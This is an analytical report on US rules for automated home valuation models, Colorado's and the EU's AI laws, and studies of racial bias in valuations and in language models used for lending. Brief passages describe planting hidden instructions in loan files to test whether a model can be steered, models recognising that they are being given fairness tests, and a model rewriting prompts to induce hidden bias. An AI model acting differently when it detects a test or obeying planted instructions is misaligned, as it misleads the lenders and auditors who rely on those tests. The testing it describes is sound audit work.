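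Lenders also use AVMs to review a completed appraisal or collateral evaluation. The agencies left these reviews out of the rule, reasoning that the original valuation determines the home's value and the review is a separate check, however much later it takes place. Critics wanted the reviews covered so that all AVMs in housing finance would meet one standard and lenders would catch discriminatory valuations. They have a point. An AVM that undervalues homes in one district will make accurate appraisals there look inflated, and the lender may delay or refuse good loans.

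The exclusion for appraisers' own use of AVMs is easier to defend. Appraisers already have to support their valuations without the model, and a lender could hardly supervise the software of every independent appraiser it works with. One commenter feared that appraisers would misapply results from AVMs without quality controls. Others replied that appraisers seldom use AVMs, partly because the better ones cost too much, and that extra compliance costs would discourage them from using one to catch obvious errors.

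The last exclusion is for firms that only service loans, which means collecting payments and dealing with borrowers who fall behind. The agencies used the Truth in Lending Act's definition of an originator because other appraisal rules already did, and that definition generally leaves such firms out. A commenter asked the agencies to include servicers. An originator or issuer that makes credit decisions through a servicer still needs controls for the AVM. But suppose an investment fund that neither makes loans nor issues securities buys a mortgage and hires a servicer. If the servicer uses an AVM to refuse a loan modification, neither company seems to have any duty under the rule.

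### Appraisal waivers

Many commenters said lenders couldn't check the AVMs behind appraisal waivers, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac treat their data, analytics and test results as proprietary and don't share them. The agencies agreed that the two companies should be responsible for checking these AVMs, so a lender that requests a waiver doesn't have to.

Lenders can't see inside a commercial vendor's AVM either, but in that case the agencies left the duty with the lender. The two outcomes are consistent only if whoever uses a model is responsible for it, regardless of who understands it best. Fannie Mae runs its own model and makes the waiver decision, so the company responsible for the model also understands it. When a bank buys an estimate from a vendor, the bank is responsible for a model that the vendor understands better, and it has to get that knowledge somehow.

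The borrower may be left with less information in either case. One commenter wanted Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to give consumers any valuation on which a waiver is based, but the agencies considered this outside the scope of the rule. Lenders must generally give applicants for a first mortgage a copy of the written valuations developed for their application, but the regulation doesn't require a lender to make another company provide one. A homeowner can therefore get a mortgage based on an AVM estimate that neither they nor the lender has seen.

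### What small lenders can and can't check

Small lenders complained that the agencies were holding them responsible for models they couldn't control. They have no access to a vendor's data or algorithm, no staff who could assess them, and too few loans to test a model. They also lack a large bank's bargaining power, so a vendor can ignore their questions. One commenter predicted that community banks would return to appraisals and that rural lending would suffer.

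Some commenters asked for a safe harbour and for an exemption for loans of up to $400,000 that a lender keeps on its own books. Others wanted the agencies to supervise vendors directly. The agencies refused the safe harbour and the exemption because the statute doesn't provide for either. They said the rule's flexibility would limit the burden on small lenders, and reminded all lenders that they remain responsible for a vendor's compliance with the law.

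This reply deals with only part of the complaint. A lender can measure accuracy from stored estimates and later sale prices, without access to the algorithm. But it needs the vendor to say whether the model uses asking prices, when it last changed, and which kinds of home it handles badly. Flexibility doesn't help a lender whose vendor won't answer. A short disclosure duty for vendors would have cost everyone less, since a vendor could write one document for a thousand lenders instead of negotiating with each of them. But the agencies had read the statute as applying only to originators and issuers.

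A lender can't rely solely on a vendor's tests, but it doesn't necessarily have to repeat them. It may instead judge whether the vendor's testing was good enough, as long as its procedures for doing so suit the lender's size and the risk of its loans.

Suppose a vendor reports that 85% of its estimates in a bank's county fall within 10% of the sale price. The bank would first ask who ran the test, whether the homes resembled its own collateral, and whether the vendor had fixed the estimates before the homes were listed. It could then compare stored estimates with the prices of 40 recent local sales. If the vendor's figure is right, about 34 of the estimates should be within 10%. If only 28 are, the bank has good reason to doubt the figure, because a model with a true rate of 85% would score 28 or lower only about once in 80 samples. The check is crude and would miss a model with a true rate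 of 70% nearly half the time, but it takes a small bank perhaps a day and gives it some evidence beyond the vendor's claim. An independent tester's results would be better evidence, if the bank can get them.

### Who enforces the rule

The statute divides enforcement by type of company. A bank or credit union answers to its main federal supervisor: the OCC, the Federal Reserve Board, the FDIC or the NCUA. The FHFA oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the CFPB and state attorneys general enforce the statute against other companies, such as independent mortgage lenders. This division affects how likely regulators are to find a weak control. A bank's supervisor examines it regularly and can ask for its AVM procedures before anything goes wrong, while the FTC and the attorneys general mostly act after they suspect a violation.

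Whether borrowers can also sue under the rule was disputed. The CFPB put its version in Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act. That act lets borrowers sue lenders and, for some violations, collect damages set by statute without proving a loss. A commenter feared that borrowers' lawyers would use the act to challenge lenders' AVM controls, and argued that Congress couldn't have intended this because it had placed the AVM requirements in a different act, FIRREA.

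The CFPB replied that its authority for the rule came from FIRREA, not the Truth in Lending Act. It didn't say outright that borrowers can't sue, and only a court could settle the question. But its position looks sound, because the right to sue comes from an act of Congress, and the CFPB can't extend it by choosing where to publish a regulation. A borrower who loses a loan because of a careless valuation therefore depends on a regulator choosing to act. Borrowers can still sue over discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act, whatever the AVM rule provides.

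### Is a chatbot an AVM?

Homeowners now ask chatbots what their homes are worth. McGuire (2026), in *How Brokers Are Pivoting Pricing Conversations Amid Rise in AI-Driven Valuations*, quotes an Arizona broker whose clients bring him values from ChatGPT and Claude as well as Zestimates. He treats them all as "just another opinion". A New York broker in the same article complains that chatbots often overlook a home's layout, views and quality of renovation. The AVM rule does not apply to these conversations because no lender is using the answer.

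Suppose instead that a bank employee preparing a collateral evaluation types an address into a chatbot and copies the answer, $412,000, into the file. Since the statutory definition covers "any computerized model" that a lender uses to value the home, the chatbot seems to be an AVM, and the bank needs controls that meet all five requirements.

The agencies' three-part test supports a narrower reading. A chatbot is automated, and it probably also counts as a model, since the guidance the agencies cite to define the term includes methods with qualitative inputs as long as the output is quantitative. But the last part of the test requires that the product be "designed to" estimate a home's value. The developer designed the chatbot to answer all kinds of questions, so a bank could argue that it doesn't meet this requirement.

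The argument fails if the bank has built its own tool around the chatbot. An employee who writes standing instructions, connects the model to recent local sales and has it return a dollar value has designed a valuation tool, even though the developer did not. The readings lead to different results only for casual use, as with the employee with the address.

For casual use, the reading based on the statute is stronger. The binding definition, in both the statute and the rule, depends on how a model is used, while the words "designed to" come from the agencies' explanation of it. The narrow reading would also produce an odd result, because a bank would need controls for a model that a vendor had built and tested for valuing homes but none for a chatbot that nobody had tested for the purpose. The narrow reading does keep ordinary software out of the rule, and without some such limit, a spreadsheet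 that averages three sale prices might also be an AVM.

Regulators haven't settled the matter. The 2026 model risk guidance leaves out generative AI, but that doesn't settle it, since the guidance can't change a statute. A cautious bank would forbid staff to take values from a chatbot or test the chatbot like any other AVM. If the chatbot can search the web, the test should use homes that aren't for sale, because it may otherwise find the asking price and repeat it.

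### How Colorado and the European Union divide the duties

The AVM rule makes lenders responsible for a model without giving them any right to information about it. Colorado has written a law for automated decisions that does nearly the opposite. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences consequential decisions in lending, housing, employment and several other fields. A developer must tell each deployer:

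- what the technology is for, and which uses it knows to be harmful or inappropriate
- what categories of data went into training, as far as it knows
- the known limitations and risks, including when not to use the technology
- how to use and monitor it, and how a person should review its output

The developer must also give notice of material updates within a reasonable time. The deployer must tell people it uses the technology. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the technology's role within 30 days and give the person a way to correct wrong data. It must also offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the system's output. But the law doesn't require either company to test the technology for accuracy or discrimination.

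If someone wins a discrimination case under state law, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to each one's share in the violation. A contract generally can't make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. This should help small lenders, because a powerful developer could otherwise put such a clause in its standard terms. But a lender loses this protection if it used the technology in a way the developer hadn't intended, marketed or agreed to, and the developer had met its own documentation duties.

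The law replaces a broader act from 2024 that never took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave that date in late November. Only the state attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement. The attorney general published draft rules in October and has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this promise isn't binding. He wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first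 obligations.

The EU AI Act places most of the duties on the provider, its term for the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, test for accuracy, keep technical documentation and write instructions for deployers. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works.

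A deployer can also become responsible for the provider's duties if it sells someone else's system under its own brand, substantially modifies it, or repurposes it for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Mills also reports that a 2026 regulation postponed most of the high-risk duties for uses such as credit to 2 December 2027. The act already applies in part, and European Parliament Research expects it to take full effect in 2028 (*AI Act*, 2025, a timeline updated in October 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the act too demanding and the amendments mostly cosmetic, because they extended deadlines but changed little else.

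| | AVM rule | Colorado's law | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for testing | Lender or issuer | Nobody | Provider |
| Who must document the model for its user | Nobody | Developer, if it offered the model for such decisions | Provider |
| Who must inform the person affected | Nobody | Deployer | Deployer |
| Start date | 1 October 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 2 December 2027 for most |

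Colorado's documentation duty would address much of the small lenders' complaint about AVM vendors. Adding the AVM rule's testing duty would fill the largest gap in Colorado's law. The EU act contains both duties, but no lender has yet had to comply with its high-risk requirements, so there is no evidence yet on whether the documentation is useful.

### Dividing the work in the hardship case

In the hardship case, the lender's prompt turns a general-purpose model into an adviser on loan modifications. Under Colorado's law, the developer owes the lender the documentation only if it marketed or contracted the model for lending decisions. The lender doesn't become a developer, because the law exempts a company that builds a tool only for its own use. So if the developer didn't market or contract the model for lending decisions, nobody has to document the system, and the lender alone answers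 for its use.

Under the EU's AI Act, the same lender would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to produce documentation and test results for a system built on a model it hadn't trained. This would be difficult but possible, because the act requires developers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them.

Colorado's law also leaves out tools that only summarise information for a human reviewer. A lender could perhaps avoid the law by asking the model to summarise each hardship file instead of making a recommendation. But a summary that omits the hospital bill may still lead the employee to refuse the borrower, so the lender should test summaries as carefully as recommendations.

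The lender can do much of the testing without help, but some facts have to come from the developer.

| What the lender wants to know | What it can do alone | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model read files correctly? | Compare its figures with an employee's reading of a random sample | Known weaknesses, such as poor scans or handwriting |
| Do irrelevant details change the answer? | Alter one detail in real letters and run both versions | Methods and results of the developer's own tests |
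| Can a hidden instruction steer the model? | Plant instructions in test files | Known attacks and existing defences |
| Could the model have seen the test in training? | Use files that have never left the lender | The kinds of data used in training |
| Will the model stay the same? | Rerun the same files regularly | Version numbers, advance notice and continued access to the old version |

The last row matters most in daily use. Suppose the lender handles 400 hardship files a month and tests the model at the start of each quarter. If the developer changes the model on 1 February without notice, an untested version will process 800 files before the lender's test on 1 April. Notice "within a reasonable time", as in Colorado, might arrive after the change. The lender should ask for a contract that keeps the old version available for, say, 60 days after notice, so it can run both versions on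 the same files before switching.

A small lender may not get such a contract from the developer of a general-purpose model, which may have millions of other customers, whereas an AVM vendor depends on lenders for its income. The lender could instead download a model and run it on its own computers, where nobody else can change it. The lender would still know little about how the developer trained the model, and would have to find its weaknesses by testing.

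## How racial bias in valuations was measured

Anyone testing a model for racial bias has to decide what counts as bias. Researchers who study home valuations have measured three different things as racial bias: how large a model's errors are in different neighbourhoods, whether those errors tend to be undervaluations, and whether the sale prices themselves reflect discrimination. A model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

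Suppose two homes sell in each of three districts, all for $200,000 (the numbers are invented):

| District | Estimates | Average size of error | Average signed error | Price without discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastside | $180,000 and $220,000 | 10% | 0% | $200,000 |
| Northside | $190,000 and $190,000 | 5% | −5% | $200,000 |
| Southside | $200,000 and $200,000 | 0% | 0% | $250,000 |

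The model makes its largest errors in Eastside, but its valuations there are not consistently too high or too low. In Northside the errors are smaller, but the model undervalues every home. Southside looks best on both measures because they compare valuations with sale prices. If discrimination has held the price of a $250,000 home to $200,000, a model that values it at $200,000 has no measured error. A lender can calculate the two error columns from its records, but the last column depends on what homes would sell for without discrimination. Researchers have to estimate that, and they disagree about how.

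### The Urban Institute's studies

The best-known evidence on AVMs comes from the Urban Institute, a research organisation. Its first study, published in December 2020, compared AVM estimates with sale prices in Atlanta, Memphis and Washington, according to MReport. The researchers grouped the sales by whether most residents of the census tract, an area of a few thousand people, were Black or white.

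A later Urban Institute paper, quoted in Mortgage Professional America's *Exhaustive study yielded no racial or ethnic bias, officials assert*, reported no systematic undervaluation in either majority-Black or majority-white neighbourhoods. The average error was larger in majority-white neighbourhoods when measured in dollars, but larger in majority-Black neighbourhoods as a percentage of the sale price. *Governing the Ascendancy of Automated Valuation Models* (Brown and Engler, 2023) puts percentage errors in majority-Black neighbourhoods at about twice those in majority-white ones.

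The dollar and percentage results are compatible because homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods sold for much less. A $20,000 miss is 10% of the price of a $200,000 home but 5% of the price of a $400,000 home. For credit decisions the percentage is the better measure, because lenders set terms by the loan-to-value ratio. Suppose each owner wants to borrow 80% of what the home is worth, and the model undervalues both homes by $20,000:

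- $200,000 home: 160,000 ÷ 180,000 = 89%
- $400,000 home: 320,000 ÷ 380,000 = 84%

Both owners now face mortgage insurance or worse terms, but the owner of the cheaper home is further over the line.

Low prices only partly explained the larger percentage errors in majority-Black neighbourhoods. After the researchers adjusted for differences in the properties, neighbourhood conditions and how often homes sold, the majority race of the neighbourhood still predicted the percentage error. But they had no data on the condition of the homes. If more homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods needed repairs that the records omitted, that would make the model's errors larger there.

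*Revisiting Automated Valuation Model Disparities in Majority-Black Neighborhoods* (Zhu, Neal and Young, 2022) studied Atlanta and Memphis with added data on property condition from a company called Cape Analytics. The error was still up to 5 percentage points larger in majority-Black neighbourhoods, according to National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*. Zhu, Neal and Young's *Racial Disparities in Automated Valuation Models*, the version published in a federal housing journal, adds that better data and machine learning helped to explain the errors but did not remove the disparity.

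Neal, Perry and Zhu, in *To Err Is Automated*, looked for older causes. In the 1930s a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, drew maps that graded neighbourhoods by lending risk, a practice now known as redlining. The researchers laid these maps over 2018 home sales in Atlanta and compared the AVM's percentage errors:

| Neighbourhoods | Percentage error |
|---|---|
| Majority-white | 12.5% |
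| Majority-Black | 31.1% |
| Majority-Black and historically redlined | 43.1% |

After the researchers adjusted for other factors, including sale prices, the error was 5.7 percentage points larger in redlined areas. On a home that sold for $148,296, that is an additional error of $8,453. The adjusted gap is much smaller than the raw gaps, so most of the raw difference is associated with other differences between neighbourhoods, such as the low prices in redlined areas.

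Some later writers have reported that AVMs undervalue homes in Black neighbourhoods, which none of these error figures shows. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) cites Urban's 2020 study as finding that the models "systematically undervalue" such homes. In *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Equity in Mortgage Finance* (2023), Urban's own researchers, Neal, Zhu and colleagues, write only that AVMs may produce "greater relative error" in those neighbourhoods. The difference matters because a vendor could correct a consistent undervaluation by raising its estimates, but if the errors go both ways, raising them would make the overvaluations worse.

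### Veros's study of its own model

Veros, a company that sells AVMs, reached a very different conclusion in 2022, reporting that it had found no evidence of racial bias in its model, VeroVALUE. Its economists Reena Agrawal and Eric Fox tested the model on December 2021 sales in 50 Chicago ZIP codes, where the Black share of the population ranged from less than 1% to over 95%. Veros's chief executive enclosed the study in a letter to the agencies and proposed its method as a "solid baseline" for the nondiscrimination requirement (Bozorgi, 2023). Veros would benefit if the agencies adopted it, since its model had already passed.

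Agrawal and Fox first counted the homes that the model had undervalued by 15% or more. In the median ZIP code, these homes made up about 2.5% of sales, and the share had no statistically significant relation to the proportion of Black, Hispanic, Asian or white residents.

They then looked at the median absolute error, which was 2.4% in the median ZIP code. After adjusting for the age of the housing, the number of rooms, vacancies and the share of homes sold, they again found no significant relation to race. The published coefficient and its p-value imply that the difference in median error between an all-Black and an all-white ZIP code was close to zero, with a margin of about half a percentage point either way. A gap of 5 percentage points is therefore very unlikely for this model and these sales.

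The results for large overvaluations were less reassuring. The model overvalued 5.7% of homes by 15% or more in areas with no Black residents, and 7.1% in areas where half the residents were Black. The straight line that Agrawal and Fox fitted implies about 8.5% where all residents are Black. Chance alone would produce a trend this strong less than once in a thousand tests. Veros nevertheless concluded that its model was "no less accurate in minority communities", because it had looked at overvaluation mainly to see whether the model favoured white areas.

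Brown and Engler consider overvaluations usually less harmful to individuals than undervaluations, but overvaluations can still harm a homeowner. If a lender values a $200,000 home at $235,000 and lends 80% of that figure, the owner owes $188,000, or 94% of what the home is worth. An owner who then has to sell may have nothing left after paying the agent.

### How both results can be true

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Urban's adjusted figures compare average errors, while Veros compared medians and the share of large undervaluations. Suppose five homes sell in each of two neighbourhoods (the numbers are invented):

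| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage errors | −3, −2, +1, +2, +60 | −3, −2, +1, +2, +4 |
| Median absolute error | 2% | 2% |
| Undervalued by 15% or more | None | None |
| Average absolute error | 13.6% | 2.4% |

Veros's two headline measures show no difference between the neighbourhoods, but the average error is more than five times as large in A. A single home causes this gap, perhaps one in poor condition that sold for $50,000 and that the model valued at $80,000. Cheap sales like this can produce very large percentage errors, and they are more common where prices are low. A tester should report both the median, which shows what happens to a typical owner, and the average, which gives heavy weight to the worst failures.

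The test data could matter as much. Veros used estimates its model made just before each sale, when most homes would already have been on the market, and the model draws on listing databases. Its median error was 2.4%, much closer to Zillow's 1.8% for listed homes than to Zillow's 7% for unlisted ones. Many of the estimates therefore probably already reflected the asking price. If so, the study shows that the model works about equally well across Chicago for homes on sale, but it doesn't show the same for homes whose owners want to refinance.

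VeroVALUE also returns a "no hit" instead of a value when its internal models produce very different estimates, and none of the study's three measures counts these homes. If the model returns fewer values in Black neighbourhoods, owners there lose access to quick, cheap valuations while the accuracy figures stay high.

The statistical adjustments also differ. In Veros's regression, only the share of homes sold significantly predicted the median error, which was smaller where more homes sold. If homes sell less often in Black neighbourhoods, adjusting for sales removes part of the disparity from the results. The adjustment is useful to a developer looking for the cause, but knowing that the model lacked nearby sales doesn't help an owner with a bad estimate. The unadjusted gap shows what borrowers experience, so a tester should publish it next to the adjusted one.

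The choice of cities does not fully explain why Veros and Urban disagreed. Veros repeated its claim in November 2022 after testing the model in five cities, including Atlanta, where Urban had found larger errors. But testing by ZIP code can hide a difference between Black and white neighbourhoods, because a ZIP code is much bigger than a census tract and may contain both.

Agrawal attributed the conflicting results to the use of different models. That is plausible, since a good result for one AVM is not evidence about another. HouseCanary, a rival vendor, has also criticised Urban's research. Brown and Engler acknowledge some of the research's shortcomings but still consider it the best public analysis. A blind test of several vendors' models on the same homes, with results for each census tract, would be better evidence. Independent work of this kind is still scarce. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad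 (2025) study racial and ethnic bias in machine-learning models of house prices because, they write, researchers had built very accurate models without learning how much of this bias different approaches show.

### Discrimination in the sale price

Even an ideal comparison of AVMs with sale prices could not detect the problem in Southside, because the sale prices themselves are too low. Brown and Engler warn that a perfectly accurate AVM could still prolong the effects of redlining, because it learns from past prices and uses location as an input. In the regression from the first section, Southside would have a lower district weight.

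A lender can't solve this by raising the estimate. If it values the Southside home at $250,000 and lends 80%, the loan is $200,000, the full amount the home would fetch in a forced sale. The owner would also be borrowing against value no buyer will pay for. In this case the AVM accurately estimates an unjust price, and correcting that price would require changes in who buys, who lends and on what terms.

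Discriminatory prices also distort studies that use AVMs to judge appraisers. Suppose an appraiser values the Southside home at $190,000. That is 5% below the AVM's $200,000 but 24% below the $250,000 the home would fetch without discrimination. *Do Appraiser and Borrower Race Affect Valuation?* (Ambrose, Conklin and colleagues, 2022) examined refinancings from 2000 to 2007 and found that appraisals of minority-owned homes were systematically low relative to AVM estimates. The shortfall grew when the study adjusted for possible bias in the AVM, and it did not depend on the appraiser's race.

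Researchers estimate how much discrimination lowers home prices by comparing neighbourhoods that are as similar as possible except for race. The most cited estimates come from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation. Its *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods* reports that median home values are 55% lower in majority-Black census tracts than in white tracts. Homes in Black neighbourhoods tend to be older and smaller, and local schools have lower test scores. After the researchers adjusted for these and other features, such as commuting times, nearby shops and crime, the gap was 23%, or about $48,000 per home.

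Brookings' *How racial bias in appraisals affects the devaluation of homes* repeated the analysis with data from 2016 to 2020. It compared half-Black neighbourhoods with neighbourhoods that had no Black residents. The gap was 21% in sale prices per square foot and 23% in the values owners reported to the census. A gap of that size would lower the value of a $250,000 home to about $195,000, so the Southside example is not extreme.

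The same study estimated that biased appraisals explained 9% to 19% of the gap, or 2 to 4 percentage points. Even without appraisal bias, the researchers expected homes in Black neighbourhoods to sell for about 20% less. Replacing every appraiser with an AVM could therefore remove only a small part of the gap.

### The dispute over socio-economic differences

Edward Pinto and Tobias Peter of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market research organisation, reran the Brookings analysis and got the same results. But they argued that Brookings had mistaken the effects of income, credit and buying power for the effects of race.

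They first compared only neighbourhoods with similar incomes, which reduced the gap to 16%. When they also dropped all of Brookings's other controls except the share of households headed by single mothers, the gap fell to 9%. Brookings replied that these figures came from leaving out neighbourhoods with incomes below 70% or above 110% of the local median, which excluded most of the poor Black and rich white ones. When its researchers grouped neighbourhoods by income without discarding any, the gap was at least 14% in every group.

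AEI's best evidence came later, from *Faulty Evidence and Misdiagnosed Solutions* (Peter, 2022), which kept all 23 of Brookings's controls and added the neighbourhood's average credit score. This reduced the gap across 32,998 census tracts from 21.8% to roughly zero, with homes in Black neighbourhoods valued 0.3% higher.

| Analysis | What it holds constant | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Nothing | 55% |
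| Brookings | 23 features of homes and neighbourhoods | 23% |
| Brookings | The same, plus median income and education | 22% |
| AEI (2021) | Brookings's features, in middle-income areas grouped by income | 16% |
| AEI (2021) | Income group and single-mother households only | 9% |
| Peter | Brookings's features, plus average credit score | None |
| Brookings, in reply | Various other measures of income, wealth and borrowing | 15% to 29% |

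In an earlier version of AEI's critique, adding the credit score left a gap of 13%. Brookings objected at the time that the score is proprietary, so outsiders can't see what goes into it. Peter answers that researchers routinely use credit scores, and that the Federal Reserve found in 2007 that the information behind them doesn't act as a substitute for race.

That answers the charge that the credit score is just a proxy for race, but discrimination may itself have lowered the scores. Families whose homes are worth less have less to borrow against when they lose a job, and so are more likely to miss payments. Holding the score constant would then remove this part of discrimination's effect along with any real difference between the neighbourhoods. Peter himself writes that the socio-economic disadvantage "certainly reflects a legacy of past racism and lingering racial bias". But if the score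 reflects something buyers care about and Brookings didn't measure, such as how well owners maintain their homes, leaving the score out makes discrimination look larger than it is.

AEI also asks why Black buyers with higher incomes don't flock to majority-Black neighbourhoods if homes there are 23% too cheap. But the discount isn't a bargain for buyers who later sell at the same discount. A better AEI argument is that similar price gaps appear between richer and poorer neighbourhoods where nearly everyone is white. This shows that class affects prices but, as Brookings replies, it doesn't show that race has no effect elsewhere.

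AEI and Brookings are partly answering different questions. AEI's analysis addresses whether today's buyers pay less for a home in a Black neighbourhood than in an equally prosperous white one. Brookings's figure also includes some effects of the past discrimination that made the neighbourhoods unequally prosperous. Neither regression can isolate the cause of the price gap, and estimates vary widely with the method. Neal, Perry and Zhu, for instance, estimate that prices in Atlanta's majority-Black neighbourhoods are 64% lower, other factors held constant. A lender testing an AVM therefore has no settled figure for correcting discrimination in the benchmark.

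### Paired tests of language models

A paired test uses the same case twice, so it doesn't require comparable neighbourhoods. The tester changes only a signal of race, such as the applicant's name, and checks whether the decision changes. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) describes how investigators have long used this method to enforce the Fair Housing Act, by sending buyers of different races but similar means to the same estate agent. Economists did the same with résumés in a 2004 study and found that employers called back applicants with Black-sounding names less often.

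Bowen and co-authors applied the method to mortgages in 2024. They varied the applicant's race and credit score in real loan application data and asked language models from several developers whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended rejecting Black applicants more often and charging them higher rates than otherwise identical white applicants, especially when credit scores were low. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and narrowed the gap in interest rates. Developers have long since replaced those models, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest, but it showed that a single sentence in the prompt could change the result of a bias test.

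Other tests from that period found bias in opposite directions. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) found moderate race and gender disparities that favoured women and minorities in models' assessments of applicants for teaching jobs, while other researchers found penalties against minority applicants. Part of the difficulty in measuring bias was choosing which outcome to record. *What's in a Name?* (2024) suggests that one earlier test may have found no bias because it recorded only yes-or-no answers, which can hide small differences in how favourably a model rates two people.

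In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) ran a much more careful test on five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 12 applicant profiles for each of three tasks (hiring, lending and medical triage) and gave each profile 40 names that signalled different races and genders. Over 40,726 requests, the models rated the applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked them in groups of four.

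Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons between racial groups. With that many, about two would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so they applied a stricter standard, and none met it. In hiring, applicants with Black-sounding names received ratings 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale than those with white-sounding names, and the two groups' shortlisting rates differed by no more than half a percentage point.

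Known disparities were planted in the triage data to check that the method could find bias. The method recovered a large one almost exactly (0.48 for a planted 0.50) but could not reliably detect the smallest. In the lending rankings, it could have missed a penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid.

When four candidates had identical files apart from their names, the models ranked them as tied every time. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't show whether the models were racially biased. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised other rankings by mixing stronger and weaker profiles, and balanced the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality. The models identified these as fairness tests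 without prompting only 2% of the time.

In the disguised rankings, list order mattered at least as much as any racial signal, and candidates listed first gained about a tenth of a place. In the hardship case, a lender that asks a model to compare several borrowers should therefore shuffle the files. Sorting them by date could favor borrowers who asked for help early, for reasons unrelated to their finances.

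A small mistake in building the pairs can also make bias appear where there is none. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments, applicants with Black-sounding names seemed to score 0.32 points lower when the instructions used different wording, but those names had by chance been assigned to weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

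### What a name can and can't reveal

A name is a weak signal of race, and it also suggests other things, such as social class. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. Even the direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue. A lender testing a model on hardship letters should therefore vary the neighbourhood, the dialect and the borrower's church or clubs as well as the name.

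Equal decisions also don't prove that a model ignores race. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), which Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England wrote in their own names, tested three small open models on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Approval rates and the models' confidence were the same for both groups of names. But the models carried information about race internally, and artificially strengthening it could reverse a decision. The researchers also had another language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly, and it found wording that produced bias against applicants with Black-sounding names without openly asking for it. The paired test should therefore also be repeated when the prompt changes.

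Paired tests are especially useful in the hardship case, where missing outcomes prevent a full comparison of error rates. Suppose the model would recommend modifications for 43% of Black borrowers and 40% of white borrowers based only on the facts in their files, but a Black-sounding name lowers the rate by 3 points. The lender would see 40% for both groups and suspect nothing, but swapping the names would reveal the 3-point drop.

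But a paired test can't detect errors that come from real differences between people's files. Suppose a model misreads the borrower's income in 10% of files with irregular pay slips and 2% of the rest, and that 40% of Black borrowers and 20% of white borrowers have irregular pay:

- Black borrowers: 0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × 2% = 5.2%
- White borrowers: 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 2% = 3.6%

Changing only the name on a file leaves the pay slips as they were, so both versions contain the same mistake and the model passes. An AVM such as VeroVALUE doesn't receive the owner's name or race, so swapping names would never change its estimate. The AVM in the Atlanta study had errors of 43% in redlined Black neighbourhoods, but it could pass the same test if it also ignored names. A tester can't just move the home on paper to a white neighbourhood either, because location legitimately affects what buyers pay.

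To find such errors in the hardship case, the lender can have an employee check the model's income figures in a random sample of real files and count the errors for each group of borrowers. If the errors cluster in files with irregular pay, the lender can send those files to a person until the developer improves the model.

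## What the nondiscrimination requirement demands

The AVM rule's fifth requirement is that lenders have controls designed to make their AVMs "comply with applicable nondiscrimination laws". The rule doesn't define discrimination, prescribe a test for it or limit how far a model's errors may differ between groups. Lenders have to find these standards in other laws. Federal agencies changed or moved to change several of those laws in 2026, while the text of the AVM rule stayed the same.

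### Two statutes

In the Federal Register the agencies pointed to two statutes, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 and the Fair Housing Act of 1968.

| | ECOA | Fair Housing Act |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions | Any aspect of a credit transaction | Sale, rental, financing and appraisal of homes |
| Traits in both | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex | The same |
| Other traits | Marital status, age, income from public assistance, past use of consumer credit rights | Disability, family status |

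Both statutes apply to the valuation of the home as well as to the borrower's finances. The agencies have long held that a lender may not use different standards to evaluate collateral because of a protected trait. The official commentary on ECOA extends this to the traits of neighbours, so a lender may not value a white borrower's home lower because most people on the street are Black. Almost every loan under the AVM rule falls under both statutes, since the rule covers only loans secured by a home.

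### Disparate treatment

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of race or another protected trait. The clearest case would be an AVM with an input for the share of Black residents. A modeller who deliberately drew a district's boundary along a racial line, so that the district's weight served as a proxy for race, would be doing the same thing less openly. A lender can also discriminate with a neutral model, for example by accepting its estimates in white neighbourhoods but requiring appraisals in Black neighbourhoods with equally good confidence scores.

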